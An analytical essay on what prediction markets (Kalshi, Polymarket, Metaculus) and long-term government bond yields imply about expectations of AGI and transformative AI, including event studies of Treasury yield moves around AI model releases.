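A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at all cognitive work, would also be an AGI, so it can't be more likely than AGI by any given date. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* links to markets on superintelligence with the same deadlines, which makes this easy to check. If the superintelligence market had the higher price, a trader could profit by buying Yes on AGI and No on superintelligence, because at least one of the two would pay out and together they would cost less than that payout.

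Kalshi's prices pass a similar check. The price for any company announcing AGI should be at least as high as the price for OpenAI doing so, because an OpenAI announcement would count for both. For the end of 2029, the OpenAI price was 44% in April 2026, and the price for any company was 71% in June.

The two Metaculus questions also appear to pass. In October 2026 the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for weakly general AI were all earlier than those for general AI. Most people would expect this order, but it isn't logically necessary, because a system could meet the harder question's criteria without meeting the easier one's. It could build the model car, pass the exams and fool the judges without ever playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it could have trained on thousands of SAT papers, which the easier question doesn't allow.

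Another check is to subtract the median date for weak AGI from the median date for general AI and compare the result with a direct forecast of the gap. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* got 57 months by subtraction, while the median on a Metaculus question about the gap was 26 months. That question asks about the time from weak AGI to "superintelligent" AI, though according to the post, it used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question. In October 2026, subtraction gave 38 months and the direct forecast was 28 months.

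A commenter on the post gave the main reason why this does not show an inconsistency, which is that medians don't subtract. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Robotics takes longer | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| Slow start, then fast | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |

Her median dates, 2028 and 2035, are seven years apart, but her median gap is one year. Her answers are consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap. The difference between mean dates always equals the mean gap, which is three years and four months here, but very late dates would distort the means of the real questions.

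The quartiles do allow a valid check. If weakly general AI has a 75% chance of arriving by some date, and the gap has a 75% chance of being shorter than some length, then both will hold at least half the time, so the median for general AI can't be later than the date plus the length. The same argument with the lower quartiles gives an earliest date. For Metaculus in October 2026, where the quartiles for the gap were 8 and 117 months, the median for general AI had to fall between about June 2027 and August 2039. It was November 2030, which is consistent with the other two forecasts, but almost any plausible date would have been. The check also assumes that the three questions use the same definitions and have the same forecasters, and only 357 people had forecast the gap.

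### Whether anyone could profit

In June 2026, Kalshi's contracts on any company announcing AGI were priced at 64 cents for a deadline at the end of 2028, 71 cents for the end of 2029 and 73 cents for the end of 2030. These prices implied a 19% chance (7 in 36) of an announcement in 2029 if there had been none before then, but only a 7% chance (2 in 29) in 2030 if there had still been none. There is no obvious reason for companies to become so much more reluctant to announce AGI.

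A trader could exploit this by buying Yes for the end of 2030 at 73 cents and No for the end of 2029 at 29 cents, for a total of $1.02. At least one of the contracts will pay a dollar, and both will if the first announcement comes during 2030. The trader is therefore paying 2 cents for the chance of a second dollar, which would be worth 5.6 cents if the 19% rate continued for another year.

Her expected profit of 3.6 cents, before fees and any interest, would be a return of about 1% a year on money she might have to leave on the exchange for three and a half years. Few traders would bother for that. The trade would be a very good bet if Kalshi required her to put up only the 2 cents she could lose, as it does for some groups of contracts. The displayed prices may also have come from old trades, at prices nobody would still accept. So the pattern could be a forecasting error without clearly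 showing that the market was inefficient.

Markets with nearer deadlines offer better returns. In late 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026, and in April 2026 Kalshi's price was still 15%. If the chance were the same each month and there were no news, a probability of 15% should have dropped to about 10% by then. A trader who thought the true chance was 5% could buy No for 85 cents and expect to make nearly 12% in eight months, but she would still risk a dispute over the wording. On Polymarket, the owners of a cryptocurrency vote on disputes. Astral Codex Ten explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings, which gives voters a reason to choose whatever they expect the majority to choose.

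On Metaculus, a user who notices that a quarter of the probability is on dates that have already passed can improve her own forecast, but she can't bet against people who haven't updated theirs. Her reward also depends on a question that may stay open for decades. The spot score, one of the site's scores for the weakly general question, will use only the forecasts that stood on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. Errors can therefore last much longer on Metaculus than in a busy market, although its questions describe AGI more closely than the announcements that people can bet real money on.

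## What the level of long-term interest rates says

Government bonds avoid some of the problems with AGI contracts. Far more money is at stake, nobody has to rule on whether an AI system has passed a test, and some of the bonds run for 30 years. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the interest rates on these bonds imply a forecast of transformative AI.

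People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future, or to be dead. If investors thought either outcome likely, they would be less willing to lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates. Long-term real rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were wrong and real rates were far too low.

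Real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth, so the argument works whether they expect AI to be good or bad. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while growth might raise their value.

### From a saver's choice to an interest rate

Suppose a saver can lend money for a year at a real interest rate r. If she lends one more dollar, she has a dollar less to spend now and 1 + r dollars more to spend next year, provided she is alive. She keeps lending until the two are worth the same to her, which happens when

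value of a dollar now = (1 + r) × β × (1 − m) × average value of a dollar next year.

Here β is a number slightly below 1 that represents her impatience, and m is her chance of dying during the year. The average covers all the ways the year could turn out if she survives.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar to her is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is her spending and γ is her risk aversion. If γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility, doubling her spending halves that value. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, also consider the case where the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives, approximately,

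r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²v.

- ρ is impatience, equal to −ln β.
- m is the yearly risk of death, which for the whole economy means extinction.
- γ is risk aversion, and g is the expected yearly growth in spending per person.
- v is the variance of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

The last term is negative because people save more when they are unsure about the future. They do so because a dollar matters most if things go badly. The term is usually tiny. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of two percentage points in yearly growth, it lowers the real rate by 0.08 points. If AI raised the standard deviation to ten points, the term would lower the rate by two points.

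With γ at 1, impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, and no death risk or uncertainty, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define good transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the same equation would give a real rate of 31%. Real rates in the data they used never exceeded 5%.

### A bond whose payout may be worthless

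The 31% figure assumes certainty, which nobody has. The effect of a mere chance of transformative AI is much smaller.

Consider a bond that pays a dollar, adjusted for inflation, in T years. Suppose there is a probability q that by then either everyone is dead or everyone is so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, treat these two extremes in the same way. The bond is useful only in the remaining cases, so investors will pay 1 − q times what they would otherwise pay. Its yield, the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it to the end, rises by

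−ln(1 − q)/T.

If a 30-year bond would yield 2% without AI, it would cost about 55 cents per dollar of payout. If q is 20%, the bond costs 44 cents and yields 2.7%.

| Chance that the payout becomes worthless before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
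| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

"Worthless" is only a slight exaggeration if growth is explosive. If AI raised growth from 2% to 30% halfway through the bond's life, people would be spending about 38 times as much at the end as they would have if growth had stayed at 2%. With γ at 1, the dollar would be worth less than 3% as much to them as it would have been otherwise.

As the probability that AI will transform the world increases, the yield on a 30-year bond rises slowly at first, because investors still value the payout in every future where the transformation doesn't happen. A one-in-five chance of transformation adds less than a percentage point. If all of that chance is concentrated in the next ten years, the 10-year yield rises three times as much as the 30-year yield, so shorter bonds are a better test of whether investors expect the transformation soon.

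### The yield in January 2023 and in 2026

The United States sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. According to Chow and colleagues, the 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, just before they published their post. On 31 March 2026, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

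If AI caused the whole 1.15-point increase, the bond formula implies that investors' probability of extinction or abundance within 30 years rose from zero to 29%, or to 43% if it started at 20%. But yields also move this much for other reasons. The 30-year yield was below zero in March 2022, so it rose more in the nine months after that than in the three years that followed. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 came too late to explain most of that earlier rise.

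Halperin thinks the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He says AI companies' borrowing may also be pushing rates up already, and cites a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. A Reuters columnist also points to AI spending, which Goldman Sachs expects to total $7.6 trillion over five years, and blames an oil shock for some of the turbulence in bond prices. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a waste of money, so the resulting rise in yields wouldn't show that investors expect 30% growth.

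TIPS yields also include compensation for the risk that interest rates will change and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are fairly small, though they also quote the economist Tyler Cowen's "law" that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

Together, these other causes could account for the entire rise in yields since 2022. AI could even have kept yields from rising further.

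The level of the yield is also hard to interpret without knowing what it would be without AI. Real rates fell around the world for decades before the recent rise (Obstfeld 2023, *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*), so there is no settled normal level for comparison. The table shows how much the interpretation depends on the yield assumed for a world without AI.

| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years implied by a yield of 2.75% |
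|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 2.75% | 0% |

### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The equation is only useful if real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues tested this with surveys, covering 89 countries over about 30 years, in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries. In a larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that governments would default.

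When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about 0.53 points on average across versions of the test. The estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1, and most were statistically significant at the 5% level. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates.

If each extra point of expected growth raises real rates by 0.53 points, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise them by about 15 points. That is a very large increase, though only about half what the simple equation predicts with γ at 1. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because the main tests excluded cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. The data can support the claim that faster expected growth raises rates, but they don't show what would happen at 30% growth.

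Some earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, those studies used shorter-term interest rates or other measures of inflation, while the June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues again found a positive relationship over the medium term. The difference makes sense because a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy for a year or two, which can hide the effect of expected growth on rates. Over ten years, prices and wages have time to adjust.

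Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with the growth that followed in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, but the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than the charts appear to show. Taken literally, the relationship implied American growth of 2.6% a year for the decade after 2022, though the researchers warned that this takes the result "far too seriously".

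The evidence on death risk is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects to die early may still save for her children, and she would not have that reason to save if she expected human extinction. The researchers found essentially no direct evidence on how the risk of extinction affects interest rates.

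### Investors who ignore AI and believers who can't borrow

Interest rates may be low because bond investors have never thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, but they estimate that traders who spotted such a mistake could gain at least $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone. Even if most savers ignored AI, bond prices would still be right if enough professional traders paid attention.

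Investors' neglect of AI was a more plausible explanation in January 2023 than it is now. AI companies are spending tens of billions of dollars because they expect rapid progress. In February 2026, share prices fell after the publication of a widely read essay about a scenario in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and consumer demand, although the Mercatus Center interview describes the connection as alleged. Bond yields have also changed around the time AI models were released. Investors are evidently aware of AI, but they may still not have worked out how it would affect a bond that matures in 2056.

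A trader who thinks real rates are too low can borrow 30-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back later. If the yield rises by one percentage point, the price of a bond that makes a single payment at maturity falls by about 26%, and she makes a large profit. But the supposed $1 trillion is harder to collect because, as with AGI contracts, her profit is useful only if other investors change their minds before AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich.

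Alternatively, she could borrow at today's rates and spend the money now, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at close to the government's rate, particularly for spending on things like holidays or AI safety research.

Chow and colleagues reply that models that limit borrowing still predict a rise in real rates. In one such model, nobody can borrow, and the interest rate depends on the person who most wants to save. If everybody expects faster growth, even that person wants to save less, and the rate rises by the same amount as in the simple equation.

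This is a good answer if everyone shares the same forecast, but people disagree about AI. The person most eager to save then probably doubts that transformative AI is coming. Believers who can't borrow can at most stop lending, and the sceptics may have enough money to keep rates low. If bond prices, like contract prices, roughly reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, as the post argues, low rates may be weak evidence of what the best-informed people think.

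### When growth doesn't make people save less

Some investors may think the economy will either boom because of AI or stagnate without it. A dollar is worth more to people in a stagnant economy, so the possibility of stagnation lowers interest rates. This effect can be large enough to hide a substantial chance of transformative AI.

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, which gives a real rate of 3% with γ at 1 and impatience of 1%. They then come to believe that AI has a 50% chance of bringing abundance within 30 years, but that growth will otherwise stop because populations are ageing. Without abundance, the equation gives a rate of only 1%. Adding 2.3 points for the chance of abundance gives a 30-year yield of 3.3%, barely higher than before.

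Chow and colleagues reply that uncertainty doesn't change the basic logic, because investors give more weight to outcomes in which they would be poorer. They are right, but the yield therefore reflects expectations about ordinary growth as well as about AI. In this example, stagnation can offset a couple of percentage points at most, which could hide a 50% chance of transformative AI but not a 90% chance.

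Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a different objection from Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the existing ones. If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them, and extra money would be worth much less to them. But money saved until 2056 might buy a cure for dementia, which no amount can buy today. People would then have a reason to save more, and interest rates could fall.

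Chow and colleagues concede the point for good outcomes. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however much people consume. They note a similar exception for people who care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, since growth that raises all incomes equally would leave them no more satisfied. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction, because both apply only to people who are alive to spend money.

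### Who receives the gains

The simple equation assumes that everyone benefits equally from AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built two models without this assumption. In one, expecting transformative AI raises interest rates sharply before it arrives, while in the other, expecting it lowers them.

In the first, which Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes, AI takes over all human work when it arrives. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households control more of them. A household's share is proportional to

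(its capital ÷ average capital)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more, so each household has a reason to save more before AI arrives. But if they all save more, none of them gets a larger share, even though they have all spent less.

Maresca took arrival dates from Metaculus and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and assumed productivity would grow by 30% a year afterwards. The one-year interest rate rose to between 10% and 16% with λ at 1, but was about 3% with λ at 0, which is Chow and colleagues' case without extinction risk.

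That 3% is close to the 2.8% the model would give without AI, which is the sum of 1% for impatience and 1.8% for ordinary growth. AI is unlikely to arrive in any single year, so the prospect of growth from AI barely affects the rate on one-year loans, and the original argument depends on longer bonds. Competition for AI wealth, by contrast, raises short-term rates too, because extra capital could be worth so much if AI does arrive.

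In the model, interest rates rise even though everyone saves more, because only capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour. A household that lends its money gives up that claim and wants a higher interest rate in return. The extra saving still lowers the ordinary return on capital, such as the rent on a machine. The rise in interest rates depends on which kinds of wealth give a claim on AI labour. If government bonds also gave one, lenders would not need this compensation, and the model would imply that bond rates fall along with the return on capital.

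The second model includes people who don't share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* quotes a summary in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe real interest rate falls to near zero. Yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

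Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI threatens. They expect to become poorer while the economy grows, so they save more. In the simple equation, with γ at 1 and impatience of 1%, people who expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year will accept a real interest rate of zero.

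Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its reluctance to save would have the most influence on interest rates because it would hold most of the wealth. They also thought growth above 30% would be impossible unless the benefits spread throughout the economy. The first argument fails if the elite holds shares and everyone else holds the bonds. The second is more persuasive, but it applies less well to the 11% growth in Maresca's model, which is still several times today's rate.

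Saving by rich people may also lower interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom enriches households that save much of any extra wealth. Their saving lowers rates, so rates can fall without anyone expecting to become poorer.

Blockworks, a financial news company, quotes Maresca as saying that his two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A real yield of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with the first model if investors share the Metaculus or Cotra timelines, because short-term rates of 10% or more would clearly raise long-term yields too. The second model is much easier to reconcile with current yields, because it implies that yields would hardly change even if investors fully expected transformative AI.

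### What low rates rule out

If investors saw a 90% chance of extinction or widely shared abundance within 30 years, the 30-year real yield would be 7.7 percentage points higher than without AI. The yield in March 2026 was 2.75%, so without AI it would have had to be about −5%. The lowest long-term real rate that Chow and colleagues mention is −2.4%, on a 50-year British bond sold in 2021. Bond investors as a whole were therefore almost certainly not that confident.

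A 50% chance is much harder to exclude. It would require a yield without AI of about 0.4%, which is more than American 30-year bonds paid in early 2022. The claim that investors see transformative AI as unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

Interest rates are stronger evidence against very short timelines. The American 10-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. A 50% chance of extinction or abundance within ten years would have added 6.9 points, so the yield without AI would have had to be −5.3%. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin similarly said he thinks rates rule out a strong expectation of 30% growth in the near future, and probably of 10% growth, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect. The bond formula supports his last point. With γ at 1, a 20% chance that growth rises immediately from 2% to 5% for the whole 30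 years adds only about 0.4 points.

The inference from interest rates is most robust for extinction, since new goods and unequal gains don't affect it. But it still requires investors to act on their fears. A pension fund that owes its members money in 2056 may buy bonds that mature that year whatever its managers think about AI, because they would be blamed for failing to pay only if humanity survived.

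For good outcomes, the inference holds only if the gains reach people who buy bonds and make an extra dollar less valuable to them. The inference is also more about economic growth than about the arrival of AGI. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. Using the 0.53 coefficient, an increase from today's growth of about 3% to that rate would raise real rates by only about two percentage points, even if investors were certain of it.

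Current long-term yields are compatible with investors believing there is a one in three chance that AI will kill everyone or make everyone rich in the next 30 years. Anyone who is nearly sure that one of these will happen by 2035 has to explain why bond investors disagree.

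## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Bond yields depend on central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations as well as on AI, so their level is hard to interpret. Changes in yields can be more informative if economists know when news about AI arrived. In an event study, economists list the dates of the news, measure how yields moved around each date, and average the results. Other news raises yields around some dates and lowers them around others, so its effects should roughly cancel out if there are enough dates.

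Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to releases of AI models. They chose American government bonds over shares because a share's price depends on both the profits investors expect and how much they value a future dollar today (discounting). Suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and value it at $60 now. If the price rises to $66, they may have started to expect $110, or they may value each future dollar at 66 cents instead of 60. The price of a bond that is certain to pay $100 can rise only for the second reason. The prospect of extinction or great wealth would change how people value future dollars even if they owned nothing connected with AI, so it should affect the price of these bonds.

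### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell on average, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) after the release. For a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, a fall of ten basis points raises the price by about 3%.

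Some releases disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus to separate good news from bad. They compared the crowd's median date for general AI 15 trading days before each release with its median date 15 trading days after. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where it moved earlier. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, long-term yields should instead rise when there are signs that transformative AI is coming sooner.

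Yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases, perhaps because those were not actually bad news. On a separate Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040, the crowd's probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. But that probability was above 95% from late 2023 onwards, so it had little room to rise, and the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

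### Could the falls be luck?

In a permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi compared how yields moved around the real release dates with how they moved around 5,000 sets of randomly drawn trading days. Each set had the same number of days in each year as there were real releases. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect and their timing within a year is random. For the ten-year Treasury yield, it was below 0.01 when they counted 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 0.04 when they counted 30.

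Release dates may not be random, because one company may rush out a model in response to another's. The time-shift test therefore keeps the real dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that daily changes in yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

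The analysis covers many maturities, and some would probably look significant by chance, so the table gives p-values corrected for this. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
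| AGI date moved earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI date moved later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is moderate, and it is stronger for the releases that Metaculus users apparently took as good news. Larger Metaculus revisions also tended to come with larger yield moves. The researchers ranked releases by how far the forecast AGI date moved and by how far the ten-year inflation-protected yield moved. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 with 15 trading days on each side of the release, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 30 days on each side it dropped to 0.22, which could easily be chance. Some weakening is expected because longer periods contain more unrelated news.

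### Few events, close together

The 30 releases provide less evidence than 30 independent events would, because their windows overlap. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, and each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so the average trading day falls within more than two windows. The researchers used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among nearby releases, assuming that their effects add up. Dropping any one release left the results similar. Dropping two or three could make the estimated falls in yields statistically insignificant, but the estimates stayed negative.

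Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. That is a long lead, even though some outsiders see models early: METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that when Polymarket users bet on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5, the price began to rise only four days beforehand. He adds that information about how much better the model would be had been coming out gradually for months, so bond investors could have reacted to that. We would also see an early fall if something unrelated to the releases had lowered yields.

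Other news could also have moved yields around the release dates. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out, and frightened investors often buy government bonds, which lowers yields. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty* reports that the 30-year yield peaked at 5.2% in late May 2025, after a tariff shock. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May, so the study of model releases would attribute part of any fall from that peak to Claude 4.

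Andrews and Farboodi tried to rule out such coincidences by adjusting for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. In a second check, they drew fake dates only from days with scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. The falls in long-term yields around the 17 good-news releases remained significant in both checks. The estimated changes in yields around these releases were also negative in each of three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), though less precise.

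Yields also fell in the first version of the study, which used a very different sample. That version, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, covered only 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the tariff news, and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. Average yields fell by more than 12 basis points over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. The moves were of ordinary size but tended to be downward. The researchers had expected unusually large moves in both directions, because some releases would please investors and others disappoint them.

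Some release dates also changed between the versions. Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to the end of January 2025. The date for OpenAI's o1 moved from its full release in December 2024 to its preview that September. Yields fell with either list, which is reassuring, but the changes show how much choice researchers have over what counts as the arrival of news.

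### Open and closed models

The four companies in the later version mostly release closed models, which people can use only through services run by the company or its partners. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between November 2022 and August 2025. By 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was about 18 basis points lower than at the start of the period, relative to its trend. After an open release, it was about 13 basis points higher. Across all the releases, the average change was close to zero.

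He also calculates that the falls in the original finding add up to 1.5 percentage points across the releases of 2023 and 2024, when long-term Treasury yields averaged about 4.25%. That is an implausibly large effect for a dozen or so product launches, but most of it disappears if open releases raise yields, as his results suggest.

AI companies' borrowing could also have pushed yields back up between releases. However, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI debt competes less with Treasuries as it becomes more like ordinary corporate debt.

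The evidence is stronger for a difference between open and closed releases than for a rise in yields after open ones. The difference was about 30 basis points (p < 0.01). The rise had a p-value of 0.06 and looked weaker in some of Björkegren's other tests. With 47 releases in under three years, the average trading day was within 15 trading days of about two of them, which leaves relatively few ordinary days for estimating what yields would have done without a release. Andrews and Farboodi found that their own results became less statistically significant when they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open.

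The two studies' results on Metaculus partly conflict. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that shifted Metaculus's AGI date earlier and those that shifted it later. He found a somewhat larger fall in yields around closed releases that shifted the date earlier, which agrees with Andrews and Farboodi, but that estimate was extremely imprecise. A model's performance and country of origin also did not explain why yields moved in opposite directions.

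### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the standard equation for real interest rates, yields fall if investors expect slower growth, see less chance of extinction or abundance, or become more uncertain about growth. Andrews and Farboodi estimated how much beliefs would have to change to explain the falls. They used the rates investors could lock in for lending more than ten years ahead, when AI might have begun to affect growth. The pattern across maturities showed little sign of greater uncertainty. Assuming risk aversion of 2, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by about 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts.

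Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extinction or abundance. Such a fall in growth would remove most of an ordinary 2% rate. Unless news between the releases kept raising the probability, it could fall that far only if investors started with at least 2.93% a year, which implies a 59% chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years.

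In 2025 the researchers accepted this kind of interpretation, saying that new models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. Farboodi suggested in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that investors might fear job losses and inequality, but said there was no specific evidence for this. That October, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote in a newspaper that investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. By July 2026 they considered the equation's assumptions too restrictive to settle the question. They now conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and say their data can't show which explanation is right.

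One alternative is a "savings glut". Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models it by assuming that the owners of capital, who receive the income from work that AI takes over, value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. In the long run the interest rate is

ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is their impatience, W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.5 to 1, the rate falls from 2.7% to 2%.

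Caballero's model fits the falls in yields poorly in one respect. In the July 2026 version, the interest rate rises during the investment boom and falls only once enough AI capital is in place. Good news about AI should therefore raise short-term bond yields, at least at first. But the two-year inflation-protected yield fell significantly around the 17 good-news releases.

In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig question whether Treasury bonds are safe enough for the event study to isolate discounting. If AI speeds up growth, the government collects more tax while most of its spending barely changes, so it is better able to repay its debts. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save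 only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care.

They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower nominal Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, even after accounting for faster growth raising real interest rates. The ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days around the releases they examined, which would require only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth. Andrews and Farboodi's equation implies a much larger change in beliefs about growth, in the opposite direction.

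The estimate of 70 basis points is rough, and elsewhere the post gives 101 for the same scenario. The calculation also assumes that Congress won't spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, although it spent the surpluses of the late 1990s that way. But the premise that investors see some risk in American government debt is reasonable. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the premium investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk.

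To help distinguish between the explanations, the table compares a prediction from each with what Andrews and Farboodi found. A corporate spread is the extra yield on a company's bonds over government bonds. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Companies look more likely to default, so corporate spreads widen | Spreads narrowed slightly around good-news releases, within the range of chance |
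| Less chance of extinction or abundance | Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds with the same maturity gain by the same percentage | Long-term ordinary bonds gained more |
| Savings glut | Share prices rise first, because that is how the rich get richer | The S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved no more than usual |
| Safer government debt | American credit default swaps become cheaper, and Treasury yields fall more than corporate yields | Swap prices mostly moved no more than usual, and corporate yields fell about as much |

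The second prediction follows because extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise their prices by the same proportion. The departure from this prediction was only marginally significant, but it suggests that less fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have expected lower long-run inflation.

None of the other tests is decisive. Share prices vary so much from week to week that an extra gain of 1% would be hard to detect. The S&P 500 did rise modestly in the earlier sample, according to MIT Sloan. The swaps cover only five years, and the spreads are hard to interpret because AI news may change the risk of both corporate and government default.

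Björkegren found that yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases. Safer government debt doesn't explain this, because faster growth would improve the government's finances whichever type of model it came from. Unequal gains might explain it. If closed models enrich a few companies' shareholders while open ones spread the gains, closed releases could lower yields by increasing saving, or by making bond buyers expect to be poorer, as in Maresca's second model. Open models could also lead more companies to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise yields. Unequal gains are the most promising explanation if the difference is real, but nobody has tested it directly.

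### Why a reaction doesn't mean the price is right

If the falls are real, bond investors were paying attention to AI, but that doesn't show that they have priced it correctly.

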